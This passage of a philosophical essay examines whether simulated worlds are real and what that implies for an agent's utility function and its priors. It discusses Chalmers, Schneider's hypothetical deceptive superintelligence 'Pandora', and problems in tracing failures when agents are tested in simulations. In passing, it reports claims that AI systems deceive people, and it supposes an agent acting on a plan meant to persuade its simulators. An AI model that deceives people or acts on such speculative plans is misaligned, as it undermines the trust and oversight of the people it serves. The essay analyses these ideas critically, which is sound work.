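Chalmers reaches a conclusion like Putnam's without starting from a theory of reference. He considers three hypotheses that nobody can rule out. Physical processes may consist of computation at some level below particles. Beings outside our space and time may have created the physical world. Our minds may lie outside physical space and interact with it, as Descartes believed.

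None of these three hypotheses would mean that there are no tables. If physicists found that electrons consist of bits, they would conclude that they had learned something surprising about electrons, as they did with quantum mechanics. If all three hypotheses are true, and the creators designed the computation to simulate a world, then according to Chalmers we are in the situation of someone who has always lived in a simulation. That person should conclude that tables exist and consist of bits.

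Chalmers's argument covers only some simulations, which matters for the obvious objection that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. It requires a computation with an element for every particle, or for whatever else is fundamental. These elements must change as the particles would and cause the inhabitants' experiences in the right way. A computation this detailed could have turned out to underlie our own physics, and he thinks it makes no difference who built it or why.

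Chalmers defended the view at greater length in *Reality+* (2022). Terry Horgan objected that experience acquaints people with spatial properties, and that a computer's contents don't have those properties. Chalmers replies in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that space in modern physics already differs from space as we experience it, since it is relative and may not be fundamental. Ordinary claims about space, such as that Michael Jordan is over six feet tall, are still true.

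### How much a simulation can leave out

Chalmers's condition about detail matters because a simulation can be undetectable without meeting it. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas and colleagues point out that a world for testing a simple robot doesn't need to include quantum physics or places the robot can't reach.

Their basic method merges states by bisimulation, comparing observations instead of rewards, and no agent inside can tell that anything is missing.

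Chalmers considers a simulation with tables but no particles, and another that fills in each room only when someone walks in. He thinks the inhabitants of such worlds would be right about much of what they see but wrong about particles or distant places. So two worlds could give an agent the same observations under every possible action and still differ, on his view, in what exists.

The extreme case is the trivial model whose state is the entire history so far. Its list of probabilities for what comes next would be far too long to build, but the model would be undetectable. It has no element for a particle, a table or a friend, so Chalmers's argument gives no reason to think it contains any of them.

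Merging states doesn't always produce the smallest model. Suppose a box has a left and a right compartment, each of which may hold a diamond, and opening one locks the other for good. The chances of finding a diamond on the left and on the right are then:

| Contents | Open left | Open right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond on the left | 1 | 0 |
| Diamond on the right | 0 | 1 |
| Two diamonds | 1 | 1 |

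No two rows match, so no two states can be merged. But the last row equals the second plus the third minus the first. A model can therefore drop the two-diamond state and represent it by giving the first three states weights of −1, 1 and 1, and all its predictions will still be correct.

Rosas and colleagues call weights of this kind quasi-probabilities. They show that a model with finitely many states can always be reduced to the smallest possible size if quasi-probabilities are allowed, but that nobody can then run it by drawing states at random. A box can't have a −1 chance of being empty, so an investigator couldn't use this model to work out what was in the compartment the agent didn't open.

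This makes it harder to find out why a test went badly. If an agent causes a disaster in a simulated world, the tester will want to trace the states back to where things went wrong, but the smallest model may have no meaningful sequence of states to trace. Even models with ordinary probabilities can't always be run backwards. Rosas and colleagues prove that a model can be run backwards only if the next state and the action that led to it are enough to give the probabilities of the previous state, whatever other actions the agent takes. When this condition fails, a tester can still use the record of actions and observations to estimate which starting states were likely.

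Merging can also remove the disaster from the model, because an empty room behind a welded screen becomes the same state as a room with a real diamond. Rosas and colleagues allow a model's outcomes to include a reward as well as an observation, so a tester could keep the two rooms separate by adding a reward that depends on the diamond. The tester would have to decide in advance that the diamond mattered.

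### Natives and newcomers

The claim that a simulated world is real applies best to a native, someone who has always lived there. Chalmers gives the example of a person who was connected to a simulation yesterday and now seems to be in a Las Vegas casino. This newcomer learned the name "Las Vegas" before entering the simulation and still uses it to mean the city outside. The belief "I am in Las Vegas" is false because the newcomer is in a laboratory in Tucson.

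He also considers someone whose creators made both the person and the simulation recently, complete with false memories. His verdicts on the three cases are:

| Situation | Beliefs about present surroundings | Beliefs about the past |
|---|---|---|
| Native of a full simulation | Mostly true | Mostly true |
| Newcomer from outside | Many false | Mostly true |
| Recently created, with false memories | Mostly true | Many false |

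All three people could have the same apparent memories and the same predictions for every test.

Bouwsma's Tom is a newcomer in this sense, so on Chalmers's view, the genius may be right to say that Tom has no flowers. Putnam's argument has the same limit. Thorpe explains in *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument* that it may show that I have not always been a brain in a vat, but not that nobody put me in one recently. Many philosophers think the possibility of recent envatment is all the sceptic needs, but Thorpe argues that it doesn't serve the sceptic's purposes. Still, someone recently put in a vat can lose a particular diamond or person they care about, whether or not this supports a general argument for scepticism.

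A newcomer's words may come to refer to different things over time. PhilPapers' *externalism and slow switching* describes what happens if someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth without his noticing. At first, his word "water" still refers to H₂O, but philosophers who accept Putnam's view often say that it gradually comes to refer to XYZ. If the same happens in a simulation, a newcomer's belief "I still have my grandmother's diamond" might become true after enough years, even though a thief still has the real diamond.

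For an agent with a state-based utility function, the solution is to judge the move by what "diamond" referred to beforehand. This is ex ante evaluation again, and it gives a simulated diamond no value if the agent wanted one outside the simulation. But if the agent learned its goal inside the simulation, then by Chalmers's reasoning, the simulated diamonds are the ones it wanted all along.

### Pandora's Box

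In *Illusory world skepticism*, Schneider accepts that simulated worlds are real but argues that a real world can still be an illusion. She imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora that builds a simulation to deceive its inhabitants. Pandora gives it laws unlike those outside, a fake history and an invented religion, and fills its internet with deceptive AI systems. Schneider calls a world illusory when a malevolent designer deliberately distorts it on a large scale. By that standard, a physicist's simulation of particle collisions isn't illusory, because the physicist aims for precision.

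Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, answers that someone can intend to deceive people and fail. If tables can consist of bits, Pandora has made tables, even if she thinks she has fooled everyone into believing in them. Her "fake" laws are the actual laws of the world she has built, and its inhabitants can be right about them without knowing the laws outside. He grants that she could mislead people about many particular matters, as propagandists do in ordinary life, but he doubts that all of people's beliefs could be false at once.

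Chalmers has the stronger argument about motives. Suppose a careful scientist happened to build a simulation identical to Pandora's, bit for bit. Its inhabitants would have the same surroundings and beliefs, and it is hard to see how the builder's intentions alone could make those beliefs true in one simulation and false in the other.

A fake history would still be a deception. If Pandora started her simulation last week, the battles in its history books never happened, and a historian who spends a career studying them discovers nothing. Chalmers's own account implies this. The deception would affect natives of the simulation more than newcomers, who have a real past from outside it. If Pandora had forged every archive and fossil well enough, no future test would expose the deception.

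### Friends, achievements and particular people

In another simulation, the inhabitant's friends and family might behave normally but have no minds. Grace Helton argues that simulators might build many worlds like this because they would take fewer resources to run or cause less suffering. She also argues that knowing other people is so valuable to most of us that such a life would be very bad.

Chalmers agrees that living among mindless friends in a simulation would be very bad, but not mainly because the inhabitant lacks knowledge. Someone who believes for no good reason that their friends have minds, when they do, also lacks knowledge. Yet he thinks this person is only slightly worse off than someone who knows, and far better off than someone whose friends are mindless. He therefore claims only that life in a simulation is roughly as good as life outside if the two worlds have the same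 structure and contain corresponding minds.

Friendship is part of a good life, and whether an inhabitant of a simulation has it depends on the latent state. Chalmers thinks the inhabitant's word "hair" can refer to simulated hair, but that "friend" means the same inside a simulation as outside, so a simulated person without a mind would not be a friend.

Perhaps anything that behaved exactly like a friend under every test would have to have a mind. Chalmers is inclined to think that a complete functional copy of a person would be conscious. If all convincing behaviour required a mind, then every conversation in an undetectable simulation would be with something that had one. But the simulation could still create a friend only when you called and delete them afterwards, as long as each new copy remembered a normal week.

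A person in an undetectable simulation can still achieve most of what they could achieve outside it. Nozick's machine plays back experiences that the client has chosen in advance, but an undetectable simulation has to respond to anything the person might do. Someone who writes a novel there chooses every sentence and could have written a worse one. Chalmers says that a scripted life isn't really life in a simulation. But a doctor who spends forty years treating pain has achieved much less if none of the patients could feel pain.

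Newcomers lose particular people they knew outside the simulation, whereas natives have no one outside to lose. Suppose the simulation includes a copy of your sister, with a mind and all her memories. The copy may deserve to be treated as a person, but she isn't the sister you grew up with, who is still outside and may be wondering where you are.

### What evidence can do

Observations change the odds between two models according to how well each predicted them:

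odds afterwards = odds before × P(observations | real, actions) / P(observations | simulated, actions).

An undetectable simulation gives every observation the same probability as the real world would, whatever the agent does, so the odds between the two never change. If the simulation instead had a 0.1% chance of showing a glitch at each step, 10,000 steps without one would reduce the odds of simulation versus real world by a factor of about 22,000.

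Under one common rule, a model's prior probability halves with every bit added to its description. If the simulation takes 10 more bits to describe than the real world, it starts at odds of 1 to 2¹⁰, or 1 to 1,024. Those odds are the same after a million observations, because both models predict the same observations whatever the agent does.

That figure depends on choices that no observation can check. A different programming language could easily change the difference in length by more than 10 bits. There may also be many undetectable simulations. Ten extra bits can be filled in 1,024 ways, and if each gave a different simulation, together they would be as probable as the real world. A simulation that leaves out everything irrelevant to the agent might even have a shorter description than the real world. If it were 10 bits shorter, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 in its favour.

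Chalmers also appeals to simplicity. He argues that a recent move into a simulation is a less simple hypothesis than a single world throughout, because it needs one explanation for experiences before the move and another for those after it. A lifelong simulation may be about as simple as an ordinary physical world, but he thinks people who had always lived in one would still have mostly true beliefs. The simplicity argument gives you a reason to doubt that you recently entered a simulation, but it is much weaker if you remember signing the contract, because the two models made different predictions about that event. Evidence from before the move can still count even if nothing afterwards does.

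Counting observers gives another kind of prior. If you knew that nine out of ten worlds with experiences like yours were simulated, and had no sign that yours was special, Chalmers thinks you should be 90% confident that you were in a simulation. Christopher Peacocke objects that someone who really sees a cube has evidence that a simulated person lacks. Chalmers replies that if nine out of ten apparent zebras in zoos were perfect holograms, you should be 90% confident that you were looking at a hologram, even if the zebra in front of you was real. An agent whose only evidence is its record of actions and observations could not use Peacocke's argument, since the record is the same in both worlds.

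Counting conscious people rather than simulations can favour a world where other people are conscious too. Chalmers imagines a million simulations with one conscious person each and one simulation with a billion. The lonely simulations are a million times as common, but a conscious person picked at random is a thousand times as likely to be in the populated one. The result still depends on guesses about what simulators would build. Schneider, for example, argues that the builder would probably be a superintelligent AI and that existing AI systems already deceive people. She concludes that the chance of an illusory world may be below 10% but is too high to dismiss. Chalmers replies that an AI able to simulate a universe might have overcome such problems.

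### What each kind of utility function costs

A state-based utility function can value a real diamond at 1 and a simulated one at 0, but the agent must then rely on its prior for the probability that its world is real. Often that probability doesn't affect what the agent does. If the agent could achieve nothing of value in a simulation, the chance of being in one reduces the expected value of every plan by the same proportion, so the agent chooses as it would if it were sure the world was real.

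The possibility of an illusion can still change what an agent does when some plan would work only in a simulation. Suppose an agent can either make one diamond or type a sentence that would persuade any simulators to make 2,000 diamonds outside. The agent would never observe the result of typing it. If the simulation takes 10 extra bits to describe, its odds are 1 to 1,024. Making the diamond is then worth about 1 and typing the sentence is worth 2,000/1,025, or about 1.95, so the agent types the sentence. If the simulation took 20 extra bits, typing would be worth about 0.002 and the agent would make the diamond. Two agents that disagreed about the additional 10 bits could share every observation forever without finding out which of them was wasting its effort.

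A utility function over predictive classes avoids this problem. It needs no prior over undetectable simulations, and agents with the same predictions and the same utility function have nothing left to disagree about. But suppose someone offers to plant one extra flower in your garden if you let them replace your friends with mindless copies that would pass every test. If the utility function gives any value to the flower, it favours accepting. It would also favour moving you into an undetectable simulation without your sister in exchange for the flower. These are higher-stakes versions of the choice to install a screen instead of making a diamond, and a better world model wouldn't change either decision.

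Chalmers's distinction between "hair" and "friend" suggests a compromise in which utility depends on predictive classes for things like flowers and on latent states for minds. Someone who agreed with Tom about the flowers but still wanted Milly back might accept it. The agent would then need a prior only for the questions it cares about, such as whether Milly has a mind, but no observation could correct that prior if it were wrong.
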